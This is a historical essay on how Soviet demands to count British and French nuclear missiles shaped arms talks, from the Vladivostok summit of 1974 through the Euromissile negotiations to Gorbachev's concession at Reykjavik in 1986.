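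After the preliminary talks, Kissinger reported to Ford that Brezhnev was mainly concerned about British submarine missiles and seemed willing to overlook the French ones. Zubenko, who quotes the report, suggests two possible reasons. The British missiles were better, as Polaris had a range of about 4,600 kilometres, against about 3,000 for the French M-1, and carried more warheads. Britain was also a much closer ally of the United States, so Soviet leaders may have found it easier to think of its submarines as part of the American force.

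Kissinger privately accepted that the British and French missiles mattered to Moscow. In the same report, he told Ford that it was hard to see how Moscow could ignore these missiles, which "are clearly no threat to us but a threat to them". That was most of the Soviet argument, which Kissinger was negotiating against. He did not conclude that the United States should accept a lower ceiling because of the missiles.

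Brezhnev had proposed a ceiling of 2,400 launchers for each country by 1985. Until then, the Soviet Union could have 2,400 and the United States 2,200, a difference he justified by pointing to the allies' submarine missiles. Kissinger described the offer in his briefing memorandum for Ford's meeting with Brezhnev, which the State Department has published with Sonnenfeldt's covering note, *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*. Even the nine allied submarines in Semenov's statement had only 144 launchers, so the 200 extra Soviet launchers exceeded a one-for-one match by at least 56.

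Kissinger wrote that the lower American limit of 2,200 had virtually no effect on American weapons programmes in the near term. It left room for 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land, 496 Poseidon and 240 Trident missiles on submarines, and 240 B-1 bombers. That total of 1,976 left 224 places for older bombers and submarine missiles. Kissinger was bothered instead by the politics of unequal numbers and the reason Brezhnev gave for them.

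Kissinger suggested two replies. The United States could ask to reach equal totals earlier, beginning in 1984. It could also ask to have more MIRV missiles, which could each strike several targets, while the totals were unequal. The United States would have 1,320 of these missiles and the Soviet Union 1,120. The Soviet Union would have 200 more launchers overall, but Kissinger thought the American advantage in warheads would more than offset this. The second proposal would have preserved a rough balance, but Jackson could still have attacked the Soviet lead in total launchers.

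### The Vladivostok bargain

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of the first day, records Ford telling Brezhnev that anything other than equivalence between the two forces would be politically impossible in the United States, and that he needed a total of 2,400 for each country to win over Congress.

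Brezhnev complained that the Americans paid too little attention to geography and forward-based systems. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, then had to prompt him to mention third countries as well. This could mean that British and French forces were not foremost in Brezhnev's mind, although Kissinger had warned Ford that Brezhnev was often poorly prepared and impatient with detail. Later in the conversation, Brezhnev raised the matter himself. He observed that the Americans said France was out of NATO, "but it is us and not you whom French missiles can reach". He went on to complain about American bases in Japan, then said he wanted a solution rather than an impasse.

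The Americans were still open to some temporary inequality. Kissinger told Brezhnev that they were giving the Soviet Union a numerical advantage for as long as American domestic politics allowed, and Ford said that it had to disappear by 1985. After a break, with three people on each side, Brezhnev offered a limit of 2,400 launchers for each country if Ford gave him a letter.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the morning of 24 November records Brezhnev asking how the Americans would carry out the previous day's agreement to close their submarine base at Rota after 1983. Kissinger replied that Ford would give Brezhnev a letter, as the Americans had done about the 54 Titans, saying that the United States did not intend to use Rota for nuclear-armed submarines after that date. He would receive it when the two leaders signed the treaty, which they hoped to do the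 following summer. Semenov had demanded in 1972 that the Americans close their submarine bases abroad. Brezhnev now had a private promise about one of them, and he stopped asking for extra launchers.

Brezhnev then summed up the deal. Each country could have up to 2,400 launchers on land, at sea and in the air, including bombers, and up to 1,320 of them could carry MIRVs. Each missile on an aircraft with a range of more than 600 kilometres would count as one launcher, so a bomber carrying 15 such missiles would count as 15. Neither side would build new silos. The terms did not mention British or French forces.

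The equal ceiling of 2,400 restricted the Soviet Union more than the United States. In 1972 the Soviet Union had about 2,358 missile launchers on land and at sea, in service or under construction, not counting bombers. The United States had 1,710 and could reach 2,400 only by building more weapons or keeping old ones. According to minutes in the Ford Library, the defence secretary James Schlesinger told a National Security Council meeting after the summit that everyone recognized the Soviet programme could have gone beyond 2,400. Brezhnev had therefore both accepted a real limit and dropped the demand for compensation, and people soon asked what he had received in return.

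### Heavy missiles and Kissinger's denial

Schroeder, citing Strobe Talbott, an American journalist who wrote a history of the arms talks, reports that Soviet officials claimed Moscow had kept its superiority in *heavy missiles* as compensation for the British and French forces and the forward-based systems. Heavy missiles were very large land-based missiles, such as the SS-9 and the later SS-18, and the United States had no equivalent. At a press conference on 24 November, the day the summit ended, Kissinger denied any such trade: "There is no compensation for forward-based systems and no other compensations."

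The bargaining over heavy missiles that morning mostly supports Kissinger. Brezhnev had proposed a ban on bomber-carried missiles with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres. Ford said he could accept it if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heavy missiles. Dobrynin liked the idea, but Andrei Gromyko told Brezhnev that such a limit was out of the question. After a break of almost an hour, the two sides dropped both the ban and the limit. The Soviet Union stayed free to put MIRVs on its heavy missiles, and in return the Americans could keep long-range missiles on their bombers. Nobody mentioned British or French submarines during the exchange. Brezhnev did say the arrangement violated equal security, but he was talking about American bombers launching missiles from beyond the reach of Soviet air defences.

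The Soviet heavy missiles also had far more throw weight than the British and French submarine missiles. *Throw weight* is the load a missile can carry towards its target, including warheads and the equipment that releases them. Zubenko puts the throw weight of the British and French submarine missiles of 1975 at about 387,000 pounds, or 176 tonnes. An SS-18 missile could carry roughly eight tonnes, so about 22 of them would have matched the two allied submarine forces. In the Vladivostok talks, Kissinger spoke of the Soviet Union keeping 300 heavy missiles. If these missiles were compensation, nearly all of it must have been for the American forward-based systems.

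Kissinger was right that the agreed totals contained nothing extra for Moscow, but his denial was less complete than it sounded. Brezhnev had made his offer of equal totals conditional on a letter, and only hours before the press conference Kissinger had promised him one about the submarine base at Rota. Closing the base would not compensate for British and French missiles in a way that could be counted, but it did meet part of the complaint that Semenov had raised along with those missiles. Schroeder also describes Vladivostok as a package in which Moscow dropped its demands about forward-based and allied systems while Washington dropped its demand for cuts in heavy missiles. Soviet officials could describe the American concession as compensation for their own, and the Americans could truthfully say that they had never agreed to that description.

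The Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, is better evidence of tacit compensation. It was built mainly for targets in Europe and Asia but could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. American negotiators wanted to count it as a strategic weapon, and their West German allies were especially keen for them to do so. To explain why Kissinger barely raised the Backfire at Vladivostok, Zubenko quotes a passage from the Senate's 1979 hearings on SALT II. According to the passage, the United States already had a lead of more than 500 forward-based systems, besides "the substantial forces of the United Kingdom and France". On this account, Kissinger weighed allied forces against the Backfire and pressed the Soviets less hard about it as a result. The passage gives a reason for his restraint but does not establish that the two governments had made a deal.

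Soviet behaviour after 1974 fits this explanation fairly well. According to Zubenko, Moscow offered in 1976 to limit heavy bombers but withdrew the offer when the Americans would not give way on cruise missiles, and it then raised forward-based systems and the British and French arsenals again. After the two sides settled the Backfire question, with the Soviets giving assurances that they would not equip the bomber for intercontinental missions, Moscow said less about Britain and France. Zubenko infers that it had been using the issue as leverage. But Soviet leaders may also have complained less because they regarded the Backfire as an adequate answer to nuclear weapons in Western Europe.

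### The demand for SALT III

The two governments had expected to sign the second treaty in 1975, but Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter did not sign it until June 1979, in Vienna. Brezhnev made it clear there that he would not leave third countries out of the next round. Schroeder writes that Brezhnev expected Britain, France and China to take part in SALT III, while Zubenko mentions only Britain and France.

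The difference matters because Carter and Brezhnev would have had trouble getting China to join the talks. Carter could consult Britain and France as allies, though he could not commit them, but neither superpower was allied with China. If SALT III could not begin without China, the Chinese government could prevent a Soviet-American agreement by refusing to attend. Brezhnev's condition would also have given France a veto over the talks, and France did not want to take part. Zubenko reports that historians have linked France's refusal partly to its growing cooperation with the United States on submarine technology, which it did not want to endanger.

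Brezhnev's condition did not last long. According to Schroeder, by 1980 Soviet leaders were willing to leave British and French weapons out of at least the opening phase of SALT III. The talks never took place, and the United States never ratified SALT II.

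## The Euromissile talks of 1981–1983: counting in the open

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new single-warhead American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, unless an agreement with Moscow made them unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service (1983) lists 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all for West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles for West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft, much slower than a ballistic missile. Brezhnev had dropped the demand to count British and French missiles when he met Ford at Vladivostok, but the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva argued about it for two years.

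### Why the European balance depended on Britain and France

*Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment*, a CIA assessment from February 1983, lists 493 Soviet medium-range missiles opposite NATO: 243 SS-20s with three warheads each, and 250 older SS-4s and SS-5s with one each. The United States had none, so the only Western missiles in the table were 162 British and French ones. In SALT these had been a small addition to a large American force, but in Europe they were the entire Western missile force until the Pershings arrived.

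Soviet leaders maintained that the two sides were already equal. On 30 June 1981 Leonid Brezhnev told Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor who still led the Social Democratic Party (SPD), that each side had about 1,000 nuclear "carriers" in Europe, meaning missiles and aircraft. He counted British and French forces in NATO's total, along with the American forward-based systems. *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009), a Wilson Center collection of documents, includes an aide's note of the conversation and a letter of February 1982 in which Brezhnev put NATO's total at 986, including more than 160 ballistic missiles. Most of the rest were aircraft, so in his count NATO could match the Soviet total with a third as many missiles.

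By this count, the SS-20s only replaced older weapons, as Brezhnev told Brandt. Without the British and French missiles, the Soviet Union had 493 missiles of this class and the West had none, which was much of NATO's reason for deploying. Agreeing to count them would have left Washington room for fewer missiles under a ceiling, and would also have come close to conceding that NATO's new missiles were unnecessary.

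Soviet negotiators therefore needed to include the missiles in the INF talks, which didn't cover strategic weapons, so they began calling the missiles medium-range. According to Schroeder, Moscow proposed to cover every nuclear weapon with a combat radius of at least 1,000 kilometres that was in or around Europe and "intended for use" there. A French submarine missile and a British bomber both met that test. Soviet leaders weren't especially attached to the new label. In May 1983 the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, discussed merging the INF talks with those on strategic weapons, where the missiles could have been called strategic again.

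### Zero, and 300 minus 255

President Ronald Reagan announced his opening position, the *zero option*, on 18 November 1981. The United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s, including those in Asia. Neither superpower would then have had any missiles of this class, while Britain and France would have kept all their missiles.

Brezhnev called this "a mockery of reason" in his letter to Brandt, because NATO would not have to destroy a single missile or aircraft. He claimed that it would leave NATO with more than twice as many carriers and three times as many warheads. His own figures roughly support the claim about carriers. Subtracting about 490 missiles from a Soviet total of 1,000 leaves some 500 aircraft, against 986 NATO systems. He also asked why the Americans wanted the SS-4s and SS-5s destroyed, when nobody in the West had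 spoken of an imbalance back when the Soviet Union had many more of them. That was a fair question about the old missiles, but it left out the SS-20, which was more accurate, had a longer range and could hit three separate targets. By early 1983 the 243 SS-20s in the European part of the Soviet Union carried 729 warheads.

The Soviets countered with a ceiling of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft by 1990, after a first cut to 600 by 1985. Subtracting 255 British and French systems would have left the United States with 45. These could only have been aircraft because, as Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* points out, another clause banned Pershing IIs and the new cruise missiles altogether.

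The cuts would also have been uneven. Brezhnev's total of 986 included 731 systems that were not British or French. If all of these were American, the United States would have had to give up 94 per cent of its systems, compared with about 70 per cent for the Soviet Union. Britain and France would have given up nothing, which let Brezhnev tell *Der Spiegel* that he did not want to reduce their arsenals.

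### The walk in the woods

On 16 July 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, proposed a compromise to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk outside Geneva. He exceeded his authority, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*. The Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s in Europe by about two-thirds, to 75, and freeze those in Asia at 90. The United States would give up the Pershing II and have 75 cruise missile launchers in Europe. Each launcher held four missiles, so the Americans would have 300 warheads in Europe and the Soviet Union 225. Schroeder explains that the extra American warheads were to make up for the Soviet ballistic missiles' shorter flight time and the cruise missiles' vulnerability to air defences.

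The package did not mention Britain or France. Schroeder suggests that Soviet leaders could have told themselves that their monopoly of ballistic missiles made up for the British and French missiles, though no Western government would have accepted that description. The United States and the Soviet Union had dealt with the same problem in much the same way at Vladivostok, where they agreed on numbers and left each other free to explain them.

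Moscow could also have defended the numbers by adding up warheads. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov*, a study based partly on Soviet memoirs, cites a count that gives the Soviet Union a small lead even with the allied forces included. The 165 SS-20s in Europe and Asia would carry 495 warheads, against 300 American warheads and 162 British and French ones, or 462 in all. But the Western total assumes one warhead on each British missile. With two each, it rises to 526, and with three, to 590. The Soviet lead also depends on including the 90 SS-20s in Asia. In Europe alone, the Soviet Union would have had 225 warheads.

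Both governments turned the package down. Reagan's officials instructed George Shultz, the secretary of state, to reject what they called "the Soviet proposal" and restate the zero option. Moscow refused in September. Kvitsinsky later wrote that Yuri Andropov, who would become Soviet leader that November, was at first interested in the idea and ordered a study. After talking to the military, who fiercely opposed it, Andropov called Kvitsinsky naive. The Politburo never discussed it. Kvitsinsky concluded that his superiors would sooner accept American missiles in Europe than stop producing and deploying the SS-20. If he was right, the British and French forces had little to do with the Soviet refusal.

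### Andropov's offers

On 21 December 1982, Andropov made the demand more precise by offering to match the number of British and French missiles if NATO cancelled the American deployment. By the CIA's figures, he could get down to their total of 162 by retiring all 250 older missiles and removing 81 SS-20s. That would cut Soviet warheads from 979 to 486.

Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise* reported that American officials guessed the Soviet cut might come to 580 warheads, close to the 572 NATO would give up. This assumed the removal of as many as 100 SS-20s. With 81 removed, the exchange was less even, and more than half the Soviet cut would consist of missiles already due for scrapping. Andropov also left open whether the surplus SS-20s would be destroyed or moved east of the Urals, where they would be within a day's return by train.

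Equal numbers of missiles would also have left the Soviet Union far ahead in warheads. The CIA's table lists 486 Soviet warheads and 162 British and French ones, a ratio of three to one, but it counts each British missile as carrying one warhead. Counting three per British missile raises the British and French total to 290 and lowers the ratio to about 1.7 to one.

Reagan replied on 30 March 1983 with an *interim solution*. The United States would deploy fewer than 572 missiles if the Soviet Union reduced its warheads on such missiles to the same number worldwide. He set five criteria for any agreement: equal limits for the two countries, global limits on SS-20s, limits that each side could verify, no weakening of NATO's conventional defences, and no compensation for British and French forces. American negotiators had refused such compensation since 1969, but Reagan had now made the refusal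 a public condition that he could not easily trade away.

In May 1983 Andropov said he would also accept equality in warheads, "with due account, of course, for the corresponding armaments of Britain and France". Time's *Diplomacy* quotes a White House official who called this "a well-played card". The offer seemed to answer the complaint that the SS-20 carried three warheads and a French missile only one. Schroeder estimates it would have left the Soviet Union with 145 missiles, 17 fewer than the December offer.

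At three warheads each, 145 SS-20s carry 435 warheads. French missiles accounted for 98, so Britain's 64 missiles would have had to carry 337, just over five each, for the totals to match. This fits the high Soviet count of more than 400 warheads but not the Western estimates of two or three per missile. Other assumptions give the Soviet Union a very different number of SS-20s.

| Warheads on each British missile | British and French total | SS-20s with the same total |
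|---|---|---|
| 1, the CIA's count | 162 | 54 |
| 2, Schroeder's figure | 226 | 75 |
| 3, SIPRI's preferred figure | 290 | 97 |
| 6, an older estimate | 482 | 161 |

The number of SS-20s allowed under Andropov's principle thus varied by over 100 depending on a single uncertain fact about British submarines. Schroeder's figure of two would have allowed 75 SS-20s in Europe, the same number as in Nitze's package, which Moscow had rejected. The British government knew the correct figure but was not going to publish it.

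The permitted number of SS-20s would also have risen as Britain and France modernised. Together they planned to have about 1,100 submarine warheads, as many as 368 SS-20s could carry. That is one and a half times the number of SS-20s the Soviet Union had in Europe in 1983.

In late August Andropov said that the Soviet Union would destroy the 81 surplus SS-20s instead of moving them. The number in Europe would still be 162, but the change mattered for the global limit that Reagan wanted. Later that year the Soviet Union had 243 SS-20s in Europe and 117 in Asia, so destroying 81 would have reduced the total from 360 to 279, while moving them would have left it unchanged. On 26 October Andropov lowered his figure for Europe again, to about 140, and offered to stop adding SS-20s in Asia. All of these offers required NATO to cancel the whole American deployment.

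### The formula of 572

The last idea was for equal cuts of 572 warheads. The United States would cancel its 572 missiles, and the Soviet Union would remove 572 warheads from Europe. Nitze and Kvitsinsky each said the other had proposed it.

In Nitze's version, which Time's *A Soviet Walkout* follows closely, Kvitsinsky first hinted at the idea over dinner at Nitze's flat on 26 October. "Why don't you suggest equal reductions on both sides?" he asked. A few days later Nitze asked whether a cut of 472 might be possible, which would leave the Americans 100 missiles. Kvitsinsky answered, "It is 572 or nothing." On 13 November the two met in Geneva's botanic garden, where Kvitsinsky said he had instructions to tell Nitze that Moscow would accept equal cuts of 572 if Washington proposed them, and would set aside its demand about British and French forces for the time being. Nitze promised to report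 this but warned that his government would not turn a Soviet proposal into an American one. On 16 November Washington told him to reject the offer.

Kvitsinsky gave his version in the *New York Times* the following January. According to Schroeder, Kvitsinsky wrote that Nitze had made the offer, and that Washington had spent the summer and autumn looking for a way to "tacitly 'compensate'" the Soviet Union without losing face or irritating the British and French.

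The Soviet government had already told Western leaders much the same. The Wilson Center's *Information for Soviet Embassies on the Strategic Arms Reduction Negotiations* (1983) contains the message. The archive dates it 18 May 1983, but its contents match letters that Soviet ambassadors delivered on 17 November. According to the message, Nitze had worked out that the Soviet Union would keep 122 to 127 SS-20s in Europe, roughly equivalent to the missiles of NATO's other members. Later talks could deal with any increase in British and French warheads.

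The two accounts differ on compensation as well as authorship. In Nitze's, Moscow was postponing its claim to compensation, while in the Soviet message the 122 to 127 SS-20s were the compensation and only the future growth of the allied forces was left for later. Either description would have fitted the same treaty, as with the heavy missiles after Vladivostok.

The sequence of events slightly favours Nitze. He had advised Washington to warn the allies that the idea was Soviet, and American officials did so on 15 November, two days before the Soviet letters went out. But he might have given the same advice if he had encouraged the idea himself and feared exposure. Time magazine concluded that the truth might never be known. When the two men met on 19 November, Nitze accused the Soviets of misrepresenting what had happened, and Kvitsinsky insisted that the proposal was American. "Everything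 is finished," he said as he left. In both accounts, however, Moscow was waiting for Washington to propose the formula officially, so neither government would have had to admit making the concession.

The cuts were less equal than they looked. Removing 572 of the 729 warheads on SS-20s in Europe would have left 157, or about 52 missiles. But Kvitsinsky told Nitze that 120 missiles would remain, with 360 warheads. To get that result, he must have started from about 930 warheads, which means he included some 200 of the old single-warhead missiles. About a third of the Soviet cut would then have come from weapons already near retirement, while the American cut would have come entirely from weapons NATO had not yet deployed.

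The table shows what each proposal would have left in Europe, with warheads in brackets. British and French forces were the same in every case.

| Proposal | Soviet missiles in Europe | New American missiles | British and French forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero option, November 1981 | 0 | 0 | Not counted |
| Soviet ceiling for 1990 | Up to 300, including aircraft | 0, plus 45 aircraft | 255 counted |
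| Walk in the woods, July 1982 | 75 (225) | 300 (300) | Not mentioned |
| Andropov, December 1982 | 162 (486) | 0 | 162 missiles matched |
| Andropov, May 1983 | 145 (435) | 0 | Warheads matched |
| Andropov, August 1983 | 162 (486), surplus destroyed | 0 | 162 missiles matched |
| Andropov, October 1983 | About 140 (420) | 0 | Counted |
| Equal cuts, November 1983 | 120 to 127 (360 to 381) | 0 | Postponed or tacitly matched |

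Reagan's interim solution is missing because its limit on Soviet missiles was worldwide. According to the Soviet message, the Americans set their own number at 420 missiles in the last weeks of the talks. Under Reagan's rule of equal warheads, the Soviet Union could have had 140 SS-20s, the same number as Andropov's in October. But Andropov wanted 140 in Europe, in addition to 117 in Asia, and no new American missiles. Reagan's 140 covered both continents and came with 420 American missiles in Europe.

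### West German and British opinion

Soviet leaders directed much of this at West Germany, where all the Pershings were to be based and an election was due on 6 March 1983. Brandt had told Brezhnev in June 1981 that he understood the wish to include forward-based systems and accepted that British and French forces should be counted. Brezhnev reminded him of this eight months later and complained that the West German government was doing nothing to persuade the Americans.

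Brandt also raised the matter with François Mitterrand in September 1981. According to his aide's note, Mitterrand refused to have French forces included in negotiations but thought it legitimate to count a Soviet counterweight to them. He was less accommodating in public, saying of the demand in May 1983, "I will remain deaf," as Time reported.

Andropov's offers made the Soviet position look flexible while Reagan still seemed to be insisting on zero. Even Helmut Kohl, the Christian Democratic chancellor, who supported deployment, welcomed the May offer as a promising sign. His foreign minister had discussed the December offer with Gromyko in Bonn in January, and Andropov had hinted to Hans-Jochen Vogel, the SPD's candidate for chancellor, that further concessions were possible. Voters nevertheless returned Kohl's coalition. In November, 51 members of parliament debated the missiles for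 more than 27 hours, and Kohl, whose coalition had a 58-seat majority, won the vote. Time wrote that the quarrel had ended three decades of agreement between the main parties on defence. The dispute over counting contributed by giving opponents of the Pershings a Soviet offer they could call reasonable, but West Germans had many other reasons to argue about missiles on their own soil.

The demand seems to have worked against Moscow among allied governments. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* argues that by comparing its missiles with NATO's instead of America's, Moscow indirectly strengthened the unity it was trying to break. Oliver Barton's study of British government files, *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?*, shows that officials in London, for example, doubted whether the zero option was achievable or even desirable. They thought NATO needed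 missiles of this range whether or not the Soviet Union had SS-20s. But they relied on the Americans to keep British forces out of the talks, and in return they had to support Reagan's position in public.

Unease about the cruise missiles was growing in Britain. On 20 October 1982 John Nott, the defence secretary, urged Margaret Thatcher to consider a British initiative on arms control, so that the government would no longer look like "the creature of the Americans". Francis Pym, the foreign secretary, warned her five days later that any sign of second thoughts could endanger the whole programme. Officials privately looked for fallback positions. They had turned down their Moscow ambassador's suggestion that British and Soviet experts compare figures on the nuclear balance, partly because they feared this would draw British forces into the negotiations. In Barton's account, the Soviet demand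 left London less free to press Washington for a compromise that might have calmed the British public.

### Whether the demand broke up the talks

The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, the day after the West German vote, as the first American missiles were arriving. Dmitri Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, had told his Warsaw Pact colleagues on 20 October that further negotiations would be "devoid of any purpose" if there was no agreement by the end of the year and NATO kept to its deployment dates. The American deployment was therefore the immediate cause of the walkout. It is harder to say whether the dispute over British and French forces had prevented an agreement before then.

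Several sources suggest that Moscow cared much more about keeping the American missiles out than about counting British and French forces. In February 1983, CIA analysts thought that stopping the missiles had been a key Soviet goal since 1979, and that success would preserve the Soviet lead in this class of weapon and help divide Western Europe from the United States. They noted particular Soviet concern about the Pershing II, whose short flight time and accuracy threatened command posts and some strategic forces. Moscow had lived with British and French missiles for over a decade, but the Pershing was a new kind of threat. ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from an American archive of diplomats' recollections, describes a Soviet government set on blocking the Pershings without giving up its SS-20s. One Soviet official told an American reporter, "You have no business being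 here with your nuclear weapons."

The Politburo's discussion on 31 May 1983 supports the same conclusion. Andropov wanted to merge the two sets of talks and invite the British and French. Gromyko expected them to refuse, and Andropov remarked that "we don't lose anything" by trying. Ustinov suggested offering to halve nuclear weapons, including British and French ones. When Nikolai Tikhonov, the prime minister, objected that Britain and France would never agree, Ustinov replied that in that case the proposal "will sound all over the world". These men wanted proposals that would put pressure on Western governments, and they did not much mind if the proposals failed. But this discussion came late in the talks, when several of them already assumed that the missiles would arrive, so it may be weaker evidence of what they had wanted in 1981.

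If Nitze's account is accurate, the clearest test of whether leaving out British and French forces would produce an agreement came in November 1983. Kvitsinsky was willing to put off the question of those forces but would not allow a single American missile. Nitze's earlier walk-in-the-woods package also left those forces out but allowed the Americans 300 missiles, and Moscow rejected it.

There is also evidence that the allied forces were a real obstacle. Brezhnev raised them privately with Brandt five months before Reagan announced the zero option, so he did not invent the issue to counter it. The CIA emphasized Moscow's aim of derailing NATO's plans, but it did not expect Moscow to drop the demand in a compromise. Its analysts thought that Moscow might eventually tolerate a reduced number of American cruise missiles if there were no Pershings. Even then, they thought, it would probably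 repeat the offer of 162 and might insist on an extra Soviet launcher for each American one. On those terms, 81 American launchers would have allowed the Soviet Union 243, as many SS-20s as it already had in Europe. Reagan had ruled out such an arrangement both by requiring equality and by refusing compensation for allied forces.

The two Soviet demands also supported each other. To keep SS-20s while the Americans had no comparable missiles, Moscow needed to balance them against other Western missiles, and only Britain and France had any. If Andropov had stopped asking to count those but had still refused all American missiles, Reagan's rule of equal warheads would have brought the Soviet Union down to zero as well. If he had insisted on keeping the 120 SS-20s of the November formula in Europe and the 117 in Asia, which together carried 711 warheads, the same rule would have entitled the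 United States to 711 missiles, more than NATO had ever planned to deploy. Dropping the demand to count British and French missiles could have produced an agreement only if Moscow had also accepted American missiles or scrapped its own.

But if Moscow had given way only on the American missiles, its demand for 162 more launchers than the United States would still have prevented an agreement, because it conflicted with Reagan's fifth criterion. Either Soviet demand alone was enough to prevent a treaty, so the talks would probably have failed in 1983 even without the one about Britain and France.

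Some of the resistance to a compromise was American. On 24 October 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the US ambassador in Moscow had confirmed Reagan's belief that the Soviets would not really negotiate until the Pershings were in place. That belief gave him little reason to bargain hard that autumn. Some Soviet officials later thought the decisive mistake had come much earlier. Georgy Kornienko, a former first deputy foreign minister, believed that between 1977 and 1979 Moscow could have avoided the American deployment, because West European governments were then ready to tolerate the SS-20 if the total number of Soviet launchers did not rise. By his account the marshals, Ustinov above all, refused to accept that limit.

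The Soviet government later defended the walkout partly by saying that the American missiles had upset an existing parity in Europe. The column *Stalemate in Geneva* (1984) rejects this argument as self-serving. The Soviet Union had three times as many missiles as Britain and France together, so there had been parity only if one also counted several hundred Western aircraft.

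## How Gorbachev dropped the demand between 1985 and 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, the month the arms talks resumed. In 1983, an INF treaty had been blocked by Soviet demands that the United States station no missiles in Europe and that the Soviet Union be compensated for British and French missiles. The treaty Gorbachev signed in December 1987 removed the American missiles but included no such compensation. He had dropped that demand in stages, and for much of that time he hoped to get something in return.

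In October 1985 Gorbachev offered Britain and France direct talks about their nuclear forces. This dealt with the American objection that Washington could not bargain over other countries' weapons. But each country would have had to negotiate alone with a superpower, and neither accepted the offer.

### A freeze inside a plan for disarmament

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The plan had three stages, according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. The United States and the Soviet Union would first halve their strategic weapons over five to eight years and agree to eliminate medium-range weapons in Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their tactical weapons and stop testing. From 1995, they would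 destroy their remaining nuclear weapons.

Yuri Andropov had wanted to keep one SS-20 for every British and French missile. Gorbachev's plan would leave the Soviet Union with no SS-20s in Europe, so he no longer asked to match the British and French forces, only that they stop growing. Moscow also asked Washington that year to stop selling Trident to Britain. A freeze would still have demanded a lot of both countries. Britain did not expect to have Trident until the 1990s, so a freeze in 1990 would have held it to about 128 warheads by Schroeder's count, instead of 512, and left them on submarines it would soon have to scrap. France would have had to stop partway through replacing its single-warhead missiles.

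The plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had a small group of officers draft it in secret from the spring of 1985, with the support of the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. According to Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. Viktor Starodubov, a general who specialized in arms control, later wrote that Akhromeyev saw an advantage even if the Americans accepted, because the Soviet Union would keep its superiority in conventional weapons. Officers who expected a refusal could include demands they cared little about, so the freeze is weak evidence of how much British and French missiles worried them.

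Gorbachev took the plan more seriously, and so did Ronald Reagan. On 17 January George Shultz, the secretary of state, told his department's arms control group that the president thought abolition "a hell of a good idea". He added that the British, French, Dutch and Belgians were trying to talk Reagan out of it. Reagan's written reply in February dealt only with INF. In July Gorbachev hinted that Britain and France could go on modernising their forces, which left little reason for a freeze.

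### The concession at Reykjavik

When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, their governments had been discussing an interim agreement that would let each side have 100 warheads on medium-range missiles in Europe. In the first session Gorbachev proposed eliminating these missiles from Europe altogether. According to the Office of the Historian's record, he also said that the "Soviets will drop the question of British and French nuclear forces". He called this a big step, since the forces were sizeable and would grow in number and quality. He added that his proposals on strategic weapons now left out the American forward-based systems. Soviet negotiators had been complaining about both the British and French forces and the forward-based systems since 1969.

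That afternoon, Gorbachev reminded Reagan that setting aside the British and French systems was a concession and asked why the United States could not take a single step in return, according to another Office of the Historian record. Reagan was still worried about the SS-20s in Asia, which the Soviet Union could move west. He wanted to eliminate the missiles worldwide or, failing that, to allow each side 100 warheads in Europe and 100 elsewhere.

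The next morning the two men argued about the British and French forces more frankly than either government did in public. In the Office of the Historian's account, Gorbachev asked how Reagan could speak of zero in Europe when America's allies would keep their missiles. Reagan replied that he did not regard those missiles as part of NATO. He said Britain and France had them for their own defence and would not use them if someone attacked West Germany. He added that Soviet strategic forces were an adequate counter to them in any case.

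Gorbachev told him that they were not at a press conference and did not need banalities. He said the Soviets knew how far Britain had integrated its forces with NATO's, down to the targets. He also described a conversation with Margaret Thatcher about a letter she had sent to NATO's supreme commander, saying that Britain's modernised forces would make the Soviets sit up and take notice. He had told her that he had done so, and that she therefore had no reason to be displeased.

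Reagan's description fitted France much better than Britain, which had assigned its Polaris missiles to NATO. Gorbachev didn't try to answer Reagan's remark about strategic forces, which was harder to counter because the Soviet Union could destroy Britain and France many times over without its SS-20s.

Gorbachev then offered a deal, which Reagan accepted. Neither country would have medium-range missiles in Europe, and the deal would exclude British and French systems. They would freeze shorter-range missiles and negotiate about them later. The Soviet Union could have 100 medium-range warheads in Asia, and the United States could have 100 on its own territory. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union would have kept 33 of the missiles in Asia, down from 117 in 1983.

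The deal collapsed the same day because Gorbachev had made it part of a package. He wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile defences, for ten years and to test space weapons only in laboratories. This would have limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the last American offer accepted the ten years but let both sides continue all the "research, development, and testing permitted by the ABM Treaty". It did not mention laboratories, and the two men parted without an agreement.

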